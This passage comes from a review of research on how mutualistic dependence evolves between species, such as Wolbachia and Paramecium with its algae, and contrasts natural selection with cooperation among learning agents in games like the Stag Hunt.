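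Inheritance makes a partner more reliable. If a parent passes its bacteria to its offspring, the young don't have to find their own, and the bacteria do better when their host has more offspring. Sørensen and colleagues cite comparative work by Fisher and colleagues (2017), which suggests that mutual dependence is more likely to evolve when partners are inherited.

A microbe passed from parent to offspring can still harm its host. Some strains of *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that insects inherit from their mothers, make their hosts produce more daughters. Males cannot pass the bacterium on, so the extra daughters help it spread at the host's expense.

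Once a species has lost an ability, leaving the partnership becomes harder. Chomicki, Kiers and Renner found evidence in *The evolution of mutualistic dependence* (2020) that less dependent species return to living alone more often, and that partnerships in which a species cannot live alone vary less with circumstances. *Partner abundance controls mutualism stability*, a study of plants that house ants, suggests that plants with many possible partners often return to independence when the relative numbers of plants and ants change.

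### Dependence without benefit

A species can remain in a partnership that no longer benefits it, or that never did. *Paramecium bursaria*, a single-celled organism, keeps green algae inside its cell. The algae provide sugar and receive nitrogen. Sørensen and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers separated the two. In bright light, the host grew faster with algae than without them, but the algae grew faster outside the host at every light level. The host controls how many algae it contains and digests them if they stop producing sugar.

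In some strains of this partnership, neither side can now survive alone. The algae's dependence doesn't show that the partnership made them better off than their free-living ancestors. The algae may benefit in ways the growth experiments didn't detect, such as protection from viruses. Free-living algae may also do well in the laboratory partly because nothing there tries to capture them.

A model that Sørensen and colleagues discuss shows how such a trap could form. Avoiding capture by a host slows the reproduction of a free-living species. If it slows it enough, members of the species reproduce faster inside the host than outside, and selection favours passing the partnership on to offspring. They would reproduce faster still if the host did not exist. Whether the partnership benefits them therefore depends on whether it is compared with avoiding the host or with having no host at all.

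Sørensen and colleagues argue that many mutualisms began as exploitation, but one piece of their evidence is weaker than it seems. They report that 32 of 42 beneficial bacteria started as parasites, but the 2011 study they cite counted 42 origins of lasting associations with a host, whether harmful or beneficial. It found nine mutualist lineages that came directly from free-living bacteria, and signs of only three shifts from parasitism to mutualism.

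### Why selection differs from learning

For both species and learning agents, partnerships weaken when a partner has a better option elsewhere, and giving is more likely to last when the benefit returns to the giver.

Natural selection cannot take future benefits into account. In the plant and fungus model, two partners that each take 10% from the other would both grow from 202 to 357 if they both stopped. But a plant that stops first, while its fungus continues, reaches only 159, so selection removes it even if its restraint might have led to gains later. A learning-aware agent could accept the loss if it predicted that its partner would respond by stopping too.

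Selection also changes populations, not individuals. A plant can cut off a poor partner during its own lifetime, but it inherits that response from ancestors that faced other partners and perhaps other soils, so the response may no longer fit when conditions change. Microbes can go through many generations in the lifetime of one plant. This difference in speed can affect how the partners divide the gains, as in the Red King effect.

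Most of the training experiments include nothing close to the dependence that can develop between species. A learner in a Stag Hunt can always act alone, and its payoff for doing so stays the same however long it has cooperated, whereas a species that has relied on its partner for long enough may lose that option.
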